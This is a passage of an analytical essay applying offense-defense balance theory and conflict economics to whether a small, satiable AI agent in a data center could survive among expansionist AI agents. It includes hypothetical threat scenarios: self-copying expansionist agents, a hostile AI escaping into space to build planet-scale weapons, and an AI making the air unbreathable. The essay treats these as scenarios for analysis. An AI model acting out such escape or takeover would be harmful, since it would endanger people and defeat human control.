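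Snyder finds the historical evidence for the theory less convincing than it looks. Four of Mearsheimer's six case studies are Japan, Germany, the Soviet Union and Italy in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, which Snyder calls about as aggressive a group as anyone could imagine. Mearsheimer also treats Germany's restraint between 1871 and 1900 as waiting for an opportunity. If any peaceful state might just be waiting, no amount of restraint could count as evidence against the theory.

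An agent that is already 95 percent secure would be foolish to take a gamble with odds like the four losers faced. But all four were trying to dominate other great powers. Their defeats are weak evidence about the dangers of claiming unowned resources, which is where a cautious satiable agent would start.

### Selection without a choice

Growth could also come to dominate without any agent deciding that it needs to grow. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, rejects Mearsheimer's view that expansion is a rational way to become safer, and finds it preposterous to explain Hitler's foreign policy that way. He still expects expansionist states to be common among the great powers, because states that don't expand seldom become great powers.

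The idea comes from economists in the 1950s who were trying to explain why markets seem full of profit-maximizing firms when managers cannot actually calculate how to maximize profit. They argued that firms that happen to act profitably grow while others shrink. One of them, Stephen Enke, observed that nobody thinks houseflies are intelligent for being inside a warm house on a cold night, since equally clever flies are dying outside. Rendall applies this reasoning to states. He compares great-power politics to a casino where players must make large bets to play at the best tables. Some states have ideologies and institutions that lead them to expand, whether or not their leaders consciously seek influence, and these states are more likely to reach the top.

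A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be among AI agents. Suppose there are 100 agents with one unit of resources each, and none of them attacks another or becomes afraid. Ninety are satiable and stay the same size, while ten reinvest everything and double in size every decade. After a century, the ninety still have 90 units and the ten have 10,240, more than 99 percent of the total.

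It also does the satiable agents no direct harm, since each still has its unit. Rendall argues that surviving as a great power is hard, but merely surviving is not. States as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea survive without being great powers. After the seventeenth century, Sweden dropped out of great-power competition and had about three hundred years of relative calm. Prussia became very influential, and its successor, Germany, made two bids to dominate Europe and ended up partitioned. Rendall considers Sweden the better model for a state that wants security. Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands also dropped out and survived while stronger states collapsed. He compares small states to corner shops, which outnumber Walmarts even though the large stores define the market.

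Small survivors still live in a world that large expansionists shape, and skill may not save them. Rendall quotes John Setear, who doubts that Sweden and Switzerland escaped German conquest in the Second World War because their foreign policies were so much better than those of Belgium and Norway.

Selection could be harsher among AI agents than it has been among states. Modern states seldom die and rarely produce offspring that matter. Rendall thinks the United States, which began as British colonies, is the only indisputable case of a great power's offspring becoming a great power. An AI agent could copy itself as fast as it obtained hardware. If expansionist copies filled all the unclaimed space, they could grow only by taking space from others, and the small agents' survival would then depend on λ.

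Carlsmith doubts that competitors can be ranked on one scale. For example, a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Rendall allows for such cases with an example from baseball. Team A may usually beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, yet one of them can still have the best chance of winning the most games over a season. But a small agent doesn't need the best overall record if it can defend its own territory.

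Restraint can survive even among the largest powers. Rendall argues that voters generally want security more than influence, so democracies pass up some wars that would increase their influence. They have kept up with their rivals partly because they are more productive. The Soviet Union competed harder during the Cold War, but from a smaller economic base. A large satiable agent with a similar advantage might keep its rank without adopting its rivals' ambitions, though there is no obvious reason to expect satiable agents to be more productive. Expansion can also be self-defeating. Extreme nationalism helped Germany and Japan mobilize in the 1930s, but it later led to their encirclement and defeat.

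### Space and science as requirements of defense

The LessWrong post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes how unused resources could force an agent to grow. In its scenario, friendly AIs defend the Earth on behalf of governments, companies or armies. These institutions may have no interest in colonizing space, or no mandate to do so, so their AIs stay on Earth. A hostile AI then escapes into space and uses the resources there to build a weapon too large for anyone on Earth to resist, such as a laser with a beam wider than the planet. It might also send a large meteorite toward the Earth.

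From this the post derives what it calls a "minimum viable defense theorem". If resources can give someone a decisive advantage, the defenders must mobilize enough of them to defeat any weapon that could be built from the rest. The post is a quick draft and offers no formal proof, but the claim can be made precise. Suppose each unit of resources the defenders mobilize can offset λ units used by an attacker. Let T be all the resources within reach and M the part the defenders have mobilized. An attacker could use at most T − M, so the defenders are safe if λM is at least T − M, or equivalently if M is at least T/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 they need half of everything, and at λ = 9 they need a tenth. At λ = 999 they need a thousandth, which is still far more than one data center if T is the resources of the solar system.

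The formula assumes that the attacker can gather everything the defenders leave behind before anyone stops it. Watching for such a build-up and destroying it early could take far fewer resources than matching it. A commenter on the post similarly argues that a giant laser in space would be fragile, and that a projectile from Earth might wreck it using far fewer resources than it took to build. The commenter expects the advantage to shift later, because machines that surround the sun could collect far more energy than the Earth can generate. The post's author tends to agree that such structures are hard to defend, but replies that an AI farther out in space could still gather enough resources to win.

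The post also applies its theorem to knowledge. If a scientific discovery could produce a decisive weapon, defenders must discover and develop enough to withstand anything others might still invent. There is no T to divide in this case, because nobody knows how much remains to be discovered. A satiable agent could therefore keep its territory fixed and still feel obliged to expand its research and computing power indefinitely. It could limit that effort only by accepting some risk of surprise, or by sharing the work with others who also want to be left alone.

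## The view that no single balance exists, and the dispute over measuring it

The formula for a minimum viable defense uses a single λ for every attacker, target and weapon. Some writers think no such number exists, because the ratio depends on who is fighting whom, how and for what.

The Course Correct calls belief in "an" offense–defense balance the most important of ten misconceptions about the subject. In its example, an invented country called Countryland has the same weapons in three cases, but the balance differs. The defender has a 3:1 advantage when Countryland wants half the territory of mountainous Nationplace. If Countryland wants all of it, the ratio might fall to 1:1, because Nationplace has too few people to guard the whole country. Against Stateground, which has long, exposed coasts, Countryland might need to spend only half as much as the defender.

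The ratio can also reverse when attacker and defender change places. Suppose Nationplace has built its army for attack and Countryland is open plains. Countryland might then have to spend six units to stop an attack that costs Nationplace one. The Course Correct multiplies the ratio for Countryland attacking, 3:1, by the ratio for Nationplace attacking, 1:6, to get a "compound" balance of 1:2, and concludes that both countries have reason to prefer attack. But this assumes that Nationplace spends the same amount in either role. If its defense costs $100 million and its attack only $10 million, Countryland would need $300 million to attack and $60 million to defend. Defending is then much cheaper for Countryland than attacking, although the compound balance is still 1:2.

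Strengthening a defense against one opponent can weaken it against another. In the same essay, Countryland builds walls along its borders to keep Nationplace out. Stateground secretly has infectious biological weapons but has never dared to use them because the disease might spread back to its own people. The walls remove that danger, which makes an attack more attractive to Stateground. Similarly, if the data-center agent cuts its computers off from a shared network to keep one neighbor out, another neighbor could smuggle in a destructive program without fearing it would spread back to its own machines.

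In these examples, an agent deciding how much to spend on defense has to consider a separate λ for each kind of attack. Suppose a rich neighbor can spend 300 units on an invasion, against which λ is 3, and a poorer one can spend 60 units on a cyberattack, against which λ is ½. The agent needs 100 units of defenses against the invasion and 120 against the cyberattack. If neither kind of defense helps against the other threat, it needs 220 in total. If better fortifications raised λ against invasion from 3 to 30, it would still need 130.

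### One data center, four measurements

Different definitions of the balance can give different results even when the opponents and their weapons stay the same. Suppose the data-center agent owns 40 units of resources, of which 10 are defenses. For an even chance of success, its neighbor must use 20 units to wreck the building, or 60 to seize it and keep it running.

Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, lists the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones among those who define the balance as the ratio of attack spending to defense spending. This definition doesn't specify the attacker's aim. If the attacker only needs to wreck the building, the ratio is 20 to 10, or 2. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, specify that the attacker aims to take territory. They compare the cost of the forces needed to do that with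 the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Taking the site costs 60 units against the defender's 10, so their ratio is 6.

Van Evera measures the balance by the lead in resources that an aggressor needs, so he compares whole states instead of their forces. If the neighbor can use all its resources in the attack, it needs 60 units against the agent's 40, a lead of 1.5 to 1, for an even chance of conquest. He also suggests measuring the probability that a determined aggressor would conquer a target with comparable resources. A neighbor with only 40 units would have less than an even chance, perhaps 25 percent.

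Suppose cheap drones halve the cost of wrecking the building but double the cost of seizing it, because the agent can use them to harass anyone who tries to occupy the site.

| Measure | Before the drones | After the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Lynn-Jones's spending ratio, for wrecking the building | 2 | 1 |
| Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, for taking the site | 6 | 12 |
| Van Evera's resource lead, for an even chance of conquest | 1.5 | 3 |
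| Van Evera's chance of conquest with equal resources | 25% | perhaps 5% |

The agent is safer than before by three of the four measures. But its neighbor can now ruin it for half the former price, and an agent that needs a data center's output loses as much if the data center is destroyed as if it is seized. The disagreement is mostly about the attacker's aim, since Lynn-Jones's ratio would also be 6 and then 12 if he applied it to seizure. Destroying the data center doesn't help a neighbor that wants more chips, but it might satisfy one that fears a future competitor.

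Van Evera also lists narrower military measures, such as the losses on each side when an attacking force meets a defending force of equal cost. These could mislead a small agent in a different way. If the neighbor loses three drones for every one the agent loses, the agent does better on this measure, but a neighbor with a thousand times as many drones can sustain those losses. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that the ratio may also change as both sides invest more.

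In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) compares what a state expects to gain or lose if it attacks with what it expects to gain or lose if it has to defend itself. A new technology favors offense if it increases the value of attacking relative to defending. By this definition, the same technology can favor offense for one state and defense for its opponent. For example, if an innovation makes battles kill more civilians, an autocracy might see more advantage in fighting on foreign soil, while a democracy under attack might fight harder.

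### Skill, alliances and beliefs

These scholars also disagree about what should affect the ratio, including whether skill should. Blagden explains that Glaser and Kaufmann leave skill out and assume that states make the best use of their technology and geography, because otherwise the theory would be about the competence of particular armies. Van Evera, by contrast, counts military doctrine and where a state puts its forces. Between 1939 and 1941, Stalin moved most of the Red Army out of strong defensive positions into newly seized territory. This put it in a better position to attack Germany but also made a German attack far easier. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, argued in Good Authority in April 2022 that skill, determination and tactics matter more than the mix of weapons, in Ukraine and elsewhere.

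Blagden considers it meaningless to separate technology from the people who use it or the place where they fight. American weapons were less useful in the jungles of Vietnam than they would presumably have been in Central Europe, and Nelson's navy could control the sea but was little help in attacking Paris.

Fearon warns against confusing the balance between offense and defense with one side's head start. Tanks supposedly favored offense in the 1930s, yet many analysts thought defense had the advantage on the Cold War front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, where both sides had many tanks. Germany had learned to use tanks well before its opponents did, which gave it more power without necessarily making attack easier in general. An AI agent could gain a similar lead. If an expansionist agent invents a new weapon a year before everyone else, small agents are in danger for that year, even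 if the technology favors defense once everybody understands it. Fearon would judge a technology by assuming that each side uses it as well as possible, but would judge a particular case by what each side actually does. The data-center agent is a particular case, so it should take a neighbor's head start into account.

Van Evera and Fearon disagree more sharply over whether alliances should count as part of the balance. Van Evera counts defensive alliances and neutral states that join the weaker side, because both make conquest harder. Fearon objects that this comes close to the tautology that wars are less likely when states act to avoid them. It could also reverse cause and effect, since states may form alliances because they think attack has become easy and neglect them when they trust their defenses, as he suggests they did in the 1930s. If the alliances succeed, a period when technology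 favored attack counts as one of strong defense under Van Evera's definition. Van Evera acknowledges that states cooperate more closely against aggressors when attack is easy, but he thinks other effects outweigh this one.

A small agent would want to know the ratio both with and without its allies. If λ is 3 with their help and ½ without it, the agent needs 10 units of its own defenses against a 30-unit attack while the alliance lasts, and 60 if the alliance collapses.

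Van Evera finds that the perceived offense–defense balance affects the risk of war even more than the real one does, and that leaders perceive an offensive advantage more often than one exists. A neighbor that wrongly thinks the data center is an easy target may attack it, lose, and still do serious damage. The agent could prevent this by demonstrating its defenses, although that might also reveal how to get around them. But Van Evera argues that when states hide their forces, others plan for the worst and buy more arms than they need.

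### What the history of war shows

If the balance is as important as its supporters believe, wars should be more common when attack is easier. Van Evera found support for this in case studies of ancient China and of Europe and the United States since 1789. Fearon doubts that an earlier version of this research supports the theory so well. He writes that it explains peace in nineteenth-century Europe almost entirely by counting diplomacy as part of the balance, especially Britain's opposition to aggressors before 1870 and Bismarck's alliances afterward.

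*Offense-Defense Theory* (Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney, 2005) tested the theory statistically against changes over time in the number of wars and lesser military disputes between states. The results cast doubt on the claims that shifts in the balance had an important effect on these numbers and that the balance explained conflict better than other theories did. Other theories had important explanatory power.

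Because the test covered the international system as a whole, it is strong evidence against a worldwide "master key" to war and peace but much weaker evidence about any particular pair of states. If an advance makes one border safer and another more dangerous, the effects could cancel out in a worldwide total even though each matters to the states concerned.

Fearon's 1997 draft goes further and finds that wars were more common when defense was stronger. He thinks it is virtually impossible to work out a period's overall balance from its weapons, because that would require deciding whether each weapon favors attack or defense, then combining the effects of many inventions across many states. He instead infers the balance from the wars themselves, taking long wars of attrition with few decisive battles as a sign that defense was strong, and short wars with decisive battles as a sign that offense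 was.

By this method, defense was stronger between 1648 and 1789, when improved fortresses made most campaigns a series of sieges, than between 1815 and 1913. Using a data set by the political scientist Jack Levy, Fearon compared the two periods:

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
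| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | under 10 months |
| Average great-power battle deaths in these wars | 152,070 | 38,620 |

Fearon suggests that strong offense made war too risky. An eighteenth-century king could fight over a border fortress with little fear of losing his throne. After Napoleon, a lost battle could bring an enemy army into the capital. Of the regimes that started and lost a war between 1815 and 1975, 44 percent fell violently during the war or within three years, according to research Fearon cites.

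He illustrates the effect with a state that values its share of a region's territory at the square root of that share, so it loses more from giving up territory than it gains from winning the same amount. If war brings total victory or total defeat with equal odds, its expected value is 0.5, the same as keeping 25 percent of the territory in peace. If victory, defeat and a stalemate that leaves the state with half are equally likely, the expected value rises to about 0.57, the same as keeping 32 percent. Two such states would accept any division that gives each at least 25 percent rather than fight an all-or-nothing war, but each would require at least 32 percent if stalemate were possible. Fewer settlements are then acceptable to both, so negotiations are more likely to fail.

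Van Evera calls an earlier version of this argument deductively sound but finds very few historical examples of policymakers who saw strong offense as a reason for caution. The comparison also rests on only four wars between great powers in the later period, and much else changed after Napoleon. Fearon himself reports two facts that fit the usual theory. The major powers had not fought one another since the arrival of nuclear weapons, which make conquering a nuclear power extremely dangerous, and 59 of the 67 wars between states since 1815 involved neighbors or states less than 150 miles apart by water, as one would expect if distance helps the defender.

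Fearon's explanation is little reason to think the data-center agent would be safe, because a neighbor the size of a continent would not risk its own survival by attacking a single building. The neighbor would be more like Britain, which fought 19 wars between 1816 and 1980. Fearon argues that the English Channel let Britain fight colonial wars without much fear of invasion at home. Technology that made every site easier to defend would similarly protect both the data center and the neighbor, which would then have less to fear from retaliation.

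Blagden thinks the balance still has a use, but a narrower one. He thinks it helps determine whether a hostile state expects to achieve its aims by force with acceptable losses, but doesn't make the state hostile in the first place. Wars that happened are poor evidence for this, since at least one side must already have considered the conditions good enough. He therefore looks at attacks that states postponed. In 1940, Germany routed the British army in France. It was the stronger power and still had reason to attack, but it could not immediately follow the army across the Channel because it lacked the means to cross.

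On this account, the data-center agent can ask whether a particular neighbor could take its building with current technology, without first settling whether defense is generally stronger. Blagden is less hopeful about using the balance to recognize peaceful neighbors, because aggressors have reason to look harmless. He makes an exception for an island state with no boats or aircraft, which cannot attack until it builds some, so others can relax until then. An AI agent that can build drones in a week would reassure its neighbors for only that long.

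### Do shifts in the balance correct themselves?

Other critics accept that attacking can become easier but expect this to have little effect. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, points out that war deaths per person show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, despite the change from swords and horses to airstrikes and tanks. He also notes that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. He tentatively explains this by arguing that attackers need defenses too. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that helps only with attack or only with defense may not change who has power.

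A related argument is that defenders adapt. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any countermeasure that worked and cost less than the ships it saved. Owners can therefore afford to spend more on protecting more valuable targets. Similarly, when rifles accurate at half a kilometer made it easier to kill a president, the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass.

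Adaptation limits the damage, but defense can still be expensive. If the navy spends $1 billion to stop $10,000 worth of drones, the carrier survives, but the defender has spent 100,000 times as much as the attacker. A government with a large budget may accept that. A satiable agent would first have to acquire the extra resources, and it might have little else to protect with them. If the $1 billion system can protect ten carriers, an owner of ten pays $100 million per carrier, while an owner of one pays the full $1 billion. Adaptation could therefore be more expensive for small agents than for larger ones.

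Cullen O'Keefe, replying to Tabarrok in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024), objects that war deaths do not measure the balance, which usually concerns two opponents and a particular territory. Strong offense might cause more wars, but strong defense can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. The death rate could therefore stay flat even if the balance changed greatly in both directions. O'Keefe thinks territory would be a better guide. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1 percent.

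O'Keefe also notes that the deadliest wars have killed a growing share of the world's population since 1600. A commenter offered a different explanation, that wars now involve more of the planet at once, and O'Keefe called this a good point. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population, by the commenter's figure, but barely affected the worldwide death rate because it took place in one country.

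Even if the balance always returned to normal, it might do so too late. O'Keefe points out that a temporary advantage has often been enough for one society to destroy another, and a conquered people isn't helped if its conqueror later has to defend itself. A short-lived advantage can also encourage attack, since the attacker has to use it before it disappears. An AI agent's rivals might have only weeks to respond to such an advantage, compared with the years bodyguards had to respond to better rifles.

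An AI may also not need to defend itself, and Tabarrok thinks this need keeps attackers in check. O'Keefe imagines an AI that makes the air unbreathable. Humans would have to build sealed environments at enormous cost, while an AI that no longer needed human labor might hardly be affected. The attacker has less of this advantage when its victim is another AI. A weapon that destroys chips would threaten both, and the larger agent would have more chips to lose, although it could also keep more of them in hardened shelters.

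### What a small agent would need to measure

An agent that wants to stay small has to estimate its defenses before an attack, so it cannot rely on a method like Fearon's, which needs data from decades of completed wars. According to War on the Rocks, attempts to forecast shifts in the balance have often failed.

The agent also needs to know the total resources its defenses require, as well as how much they require relative to an attack. Suppose each unit of defense offsets 100 units of attack, giving a λ of 100, but the smallest working version takes 50 units. An agent whose goals need only 10 units would have to grow to six times that size to use it. A defense with a λ of only 5 could stop a 20-unit attack using 4 units.

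A neighbor's aim determines which costs of attack and defense to compare. The neighbor might seize the agent's building, wreck it, cut off its electricity or copy valuable software. It might also demand a share of the output by threatening damage. An agent that can make seizure unprofitable may still be unable to stop blackmail, since the neighbor can threaten damage without capturing the site. The agent would need a separate estimate of the balance for each aim its neighbors might plausibly have.

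Time matters because the attacker can choose when to strike. Suppose λ is 3 in nine years out of ten, but falls to ⅓ in the tenth while defenders catch up with a new weapon. Against a 300-unit attack, the agent needs 100 units of defenses in an ordinary year and 900 in the tenth. If it budgeted for its average λ over the decade, about 2.7, it would build roughly 110 units. That would be enough in an ordinary year, but a patient neighbor would wait to attack until the tenth, when 110 units would be far too few.

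## How the defense a small agent needs depends on the balance

Even if the data-center agent knew λ for a given rival, aim and year, it would still have to work out how much to spend on defense. Dividing the rival's attack spending by λ gives a rough estimate, but spending that amount would give the agent only an even chance of surviving. The estimate also assumes that the rival will spend the same amount no matter how much it values the data center.

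### From spending to odds

Economists who study conflict use contest success functions, formulas that turn the spending of attacker and defender into the attacker's chance or degree of success. A simple one is

p = A/(A + λD)

where p is the attacker's chance of taking the data center, A is what it spends on the attack, and D is what the agent has spent on defense. If λ is 3 and the agent has 100 units of defenses, an attack of 300 units succeeds half the time. An attack of 100 units succeeds one time in four, and an attack of 900 units three times in four.

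Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, generalize this formula so that one side can have an edge even when both hold the same amount of arms. If the attacker would win a quarter of contests between equally armed sides, λ is 3. Skaperdas and Vaidya's 2026 draft, *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, suggests that such an edge could come from better military technology or favorable geography.

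Theorists justify these formulas with abstract axioms or with assumptions about luck in battle. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no estimates based on real conflicts. The budgets below therefore illustrate how the defense a small agent needs depends on the balance, and their exact values should be given little weight.

### A rival that attacks only for profit

Let N be the resources that the agent's goals need, the same amount as R in the four-step argument. A rival that takes the data center gains N and also captures the agent's defenses, so the prize is N + D. Its average winnings for each unit it spends are the prize divided by A + λD. If λD is at least N + D, those winnings are below one unit however much the rival spends, and every possible attack loses resources on average. The smallest budget that achieves this is

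D = N/(λ − 1)

| λ | Defense budget needed |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1N |
| 3 | 0.5N |
| 2 | N |
| 1.1 | 10N |
| 1 or below | No budget is enough |

Suppose N is 100 and λ is 3, so the agent holds 50 units of defenses and the prize is 150. An attack of 50 units succeeds 25 percent of the time and brings in 37.5 units on average. An attack of 1,000 units succeeds 87 percent of the time but brings in only 130 on average. As in the earlier example, the rival's total wealth makes no difference.

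Raising λ shrinks the budget much more when λ is close to 1 than when it is high. Going from 1.1 to 1.2 halves the budget, from 10N to 5N, whereas going from 11 to 12 reduces it by less than 0.01N. When λ is near 1, each new unit of defense adds almost as much to the prize as it does to the resources an attacker needs to win it.

The budget here is higher than in the earlier example, where 40 units seemed to protect a data center worth 100, because a successful attacker also captures the defenses. With 40 units of defense and λ = 3, a raid of 10 units has about an 8 percent chance of winning the data center and the defenses, worth 140 units together, so the attacker expects to win slightly more than it spends. The agent can avoid this by buying defenses that are useless to anyone else, such as walls around its own building or drones that destroy themselves on capture. The budget it needs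 is then N/λ. At λ = 1.1 that is 0.9N instead of 10N, and even at λ = ½ the agent can deter its neighbor with 2N. The sudden failure at λ = 1 therefore depends as much on what the agent buys as on the balance.

A rival may also lose less in an attack than it spends on it. If half of its equipment survives each attack and returns to its stockpile, it loses only half a unit for each unit it spends. For deterrence, a λ of 3 then works like a λ of 1.5, and the budget rises from 0.5N to 2N. A rival with few other uses for its resources is also harder to deter, because it gives up little by fighting. In a model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, two parties divide their resources between weapons and production, and the less productive party builds more weapons. When the odds of winning match the ratio of weapons, a party one quarter as productive as its opponent builds twice as many.

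### A rival that attacks whatever the cost

Some rivals will not be deterred by a loss. Carlsmith's locusts are one example, and a neighbor determined to eliminate a future competitor is another. Suppose such a rival spends a fixed amount A on its attack. If the agent wants to survive with probability q, it needs

D = (A/λ) × q/(1 − q)

For an even chance, the second factor is 1, which gives the rough rule of dividing attack spending by λ. For a 90 percent chance it is 9, and for a 99 percent chance it is 99. Against an attack of 100 units, the agent needs these budgets:

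| λ | For a 50% chance of survival | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 9,900 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 990 |
| 100 | 1 | 9 | 99 |

Here, a tenfold improvement in λ always cuts the budget to a tenth, with no sudden failure at λ = 1. But the rival's size now matters, because the agent has to double its defenses whenever the rival doubles its attack. If the rival's attack starts at 100 units and doubles every decade, it reaches 102,400 after a century. At λ = 100, 9 units of defenses initially give the agent a 90 percent chance of surviving an attack, but a century later it needs 9,216 units for the same chance. If it keeps only the original 9, its chance falls below 1 percent.

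Repeated attacks further raise the budget an agent needs. An agent with a 90 percent chance of surviving one attack has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten, even if it repairs all its defenses in between. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving ten attacks of 100 units each, it needs about a 99 percent chance of surviving each one. At λ = 10, this raises the required budget from 90 units to about 944, and a hundred such attacks raise it to about 9,500. The budget grows this much because the rival spends another 100 units on each attack. If the rival splits a single budget of 100 units into ten attacks of 10, an agent with 90 units of defenses still has about a 90 percent chance of surviving all ten.

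So the defenses an agent needs at a given λ depend on what its rival wants. At λ = 3, an agent that needs 100 units for its goals can deter any profit-seeking rival with 50 units of defenses. If the rival is willing to sacrifice 100,000 units, the agent needs 300,000 for a 90 percent chance of survival.

Many rivals would fall between these extremes. Suppose a rival with a million units believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the small agent will one day destroy it. Removing that danger is worth 1,000 units to the rival, on top of whatever it captures. At λ = 3, the agent now needs 550 units of defenses to make an attack unprofitable, instead of 50. If the rival grows tenfold and its estimate of the danger stays the same, the agent needs 5,050. The rival still attacks only if it expects to profit, but its size matters again because a larger rival has more to protect.

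### How much a lead counts

Both cases assume that the odds follow the ratio of spending, so that twice the effective force gives odds of two to one. Economists call the sharpness of this relationship decisiveness and represent it with an exponent, m:

p = Aᵐ/(Aᵐ + (λD)ᵐ)

With m = 1, this is the original formula. With m = 3, a side with twice the effective force has odds of eight to one, and with m = ½, its odds are only about 1.4 to one. In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas suggests that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

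High decisiveness helps a defender that is already ahead. Against the fixed attack of 100 units at λ = 10, the agent needs 90 units for a 90 percent chance of survival if m = 1, but only 30 if m = 2. If m = ½, it needs 810. The rival that attacks only for profit becomes harder to deter when m is below 1, because very small raids have good odds for their size. With N = 100, λ = 3, 50 units of defenses and m = ½, a raid that uses one unit has a 7.5 percent chance of winning 150. No fixed amount of defenses makes such small raids unprofitable, although the agent could make them rare by punishing the raider.

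Low decisiveness nevertheless has an important advantage for small parties. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) studies situations in which participants seize and defend resources without any authority above them. Examples include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals that fight over females. Each participant divides its effort between using the resources it has and fighting over resources. Hirshleifer argues that this kind of anarchy can be stable, but only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it may give way to a hierarchy or to "amorphy", in which nobody holds a territory, as with fish in the open sea.

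*The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) reports that the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model happens at a decisiveness somewhere above 1. A calculation shows why values around 1 matter to a party that keeps its fighting effort fixed. Suppose two parties each put one unit into fighting over a pool of two units of resources, so each gets one. One party then increases its fighting effort tenfold while the other changes nothing.

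| Decisiveness (m) | Fixed party's income if the pool grows from 2 to 11 | Fixed party's income if the pool stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

If the growing party adds new resources to the pool, the fixed party keeps what it had when decisiveness (m) is 1, gains when m is below 1, and loses almost everything when m is above 1. If the pool does not grow, the fixed party loses resources at every level of m, but more slowly when m is low.

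Hirshleifer's second condition matters just as much to a satiable agent. An agent that needs 100 units for its goals and owns 120 can spend at most 20 on defense. If it spends more, it can't meet its goals even if the defenses hold. Levine and Modica argue in *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies* that in the long run conflict favors societies that maximize what they have left after meeting subsistence needs and other claims on their output. A satiable agent with very modest needs would have more to spare for defense than an equally large agent with greater needs, but it would have nothing to spare if it had sold or given away everything beyond its needs.

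### The paradox of power

Some of this research seems much more encouraging for the weak. Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* describes Hirshleifer's basic model, in which two parties pool what they produce and divide it according to their fighting effort. With m = 1, both put the same amount into fighting and get the same income, as long as the richer one has no more than three times the resources of the poorer one. Beyond that ratio, the poorer party puts everything it has into fighting and gets less income than its rival, but the gap in income is proportionally smaller than the gap in resources. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power, and his examples include Vietnam's war against the United States and poor nomads who preyed on rich cities.

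Suppose one party has 100 units and the other has one. The small party puts its whole unit into fighting, and the large one does best by putting about nine units into fighting and the rest into production. The small party then has about a tenth of the combined fighting effort, so it takes about a tenth of what the large party produces, or about nine units, which is nine times what it started with.

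A data-center agent could not copy this strategy, because it runs on its data center and so cannot turn all of it into arms. The result also depends on the large party choosing to put only nine units into fighting. It wants to produce, and more weapons would reduce its output by more than they would save. If it put 50 units into weapons anyway, the small party would get about one unit, roughly what it started with. As with the two budget formulas, the small party does well against a rival that weighs what it would lose by fighting.

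Hausken reaches a more optimistic result than Hirshleifer by modeling each side as a group whose members may leave the fighting to others. Production and fighting can then coexist even when decisiveness is well above 1, although high decisiveness still makes that coexistence easier to upset. Hausken's model might suit human armies, but a thousand copies of an expansionist agent that share a single goal have little reason to shirk, so Hirshleifer's model, which treats each side as a single actor, may describe them better.

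### Walls without swords

The parties in Hirshleifer's basic model use the same arms to attack and defend. *Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) separates offensive weapons from fortifications. It focuses on the conditions for a nonaggressive equilibrium, in which nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and all claims to property are fully secure. This resembles the case of the profit-seeking rival, except that every party is both a possible attacker and a possible target. Once everyone's fortifications are strong enough, even the first unit of offensive weapons would earn its owner less than it costs, so nobody buys any.

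An agent that keeps its fortifications fixed can survive in such a world while others grow, because their growth does not by itself make attack more profitable. The danger is that a growing neighbor gets better at making weapons. If it learns to make twice as many with the same resources, λ falls by half. An agent that was safe with a budget of N at λ = 2 would then face a λ of 1, where no budget is enough if the neighbor can capture its defenses. If the neighbor also becomes twice as productive at everything else, it gives up twice as much output for each unit of resources it diverts to war, and the two changes cancel out.

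In later work on territorial disputes, Grossman considers how the wear and obsolescence of fortifications affect the chance of a peaceful settlement. Because fortifications wear out, a satiable agent has to keep replacing them indefinitely. If 50 units lose a tenth of their value each year, the agent has to replace five units a year. Obsolescence is harder to plan for, since a new weapon can make all 50 units worthless at once.

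Settling with a rival also takes resources. Skaperdas explains that two sides will often divide resources peacefully according to their chances of winning, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over and most people dislike large risks. So a rival with a 10 percent chance of taking a data center worth 100 units might accept 10 units a year of output, or some other tribute, to leave it alone. A satiable agent would therefore need a reserve for tribute as well as one for defense.

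### When spending grows on both sides

All the budgets so far assume that λ stays the same however much the two sides spend. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe drop this assumption in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* They propose a measure called ratio-for-success, which is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attack that reaches a chosen level of success, so a higher ratio means an easier attack. With the simple formula, the ratio for an even chance is 1/λ at any level of defensive investment. They argue that in some kinds of conflict the ratio rises at first as the defender invests more, and then falls.

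Their model of a ground invasion shows why. An attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border, and the defender, which doesn't know where the attack will come, spreads its forces evenly. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and no more than one unit of force fits at any point. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where it meets only a tenth of a unit of defenders. It loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. The results for larger but equal forces are:

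| Force on each side | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

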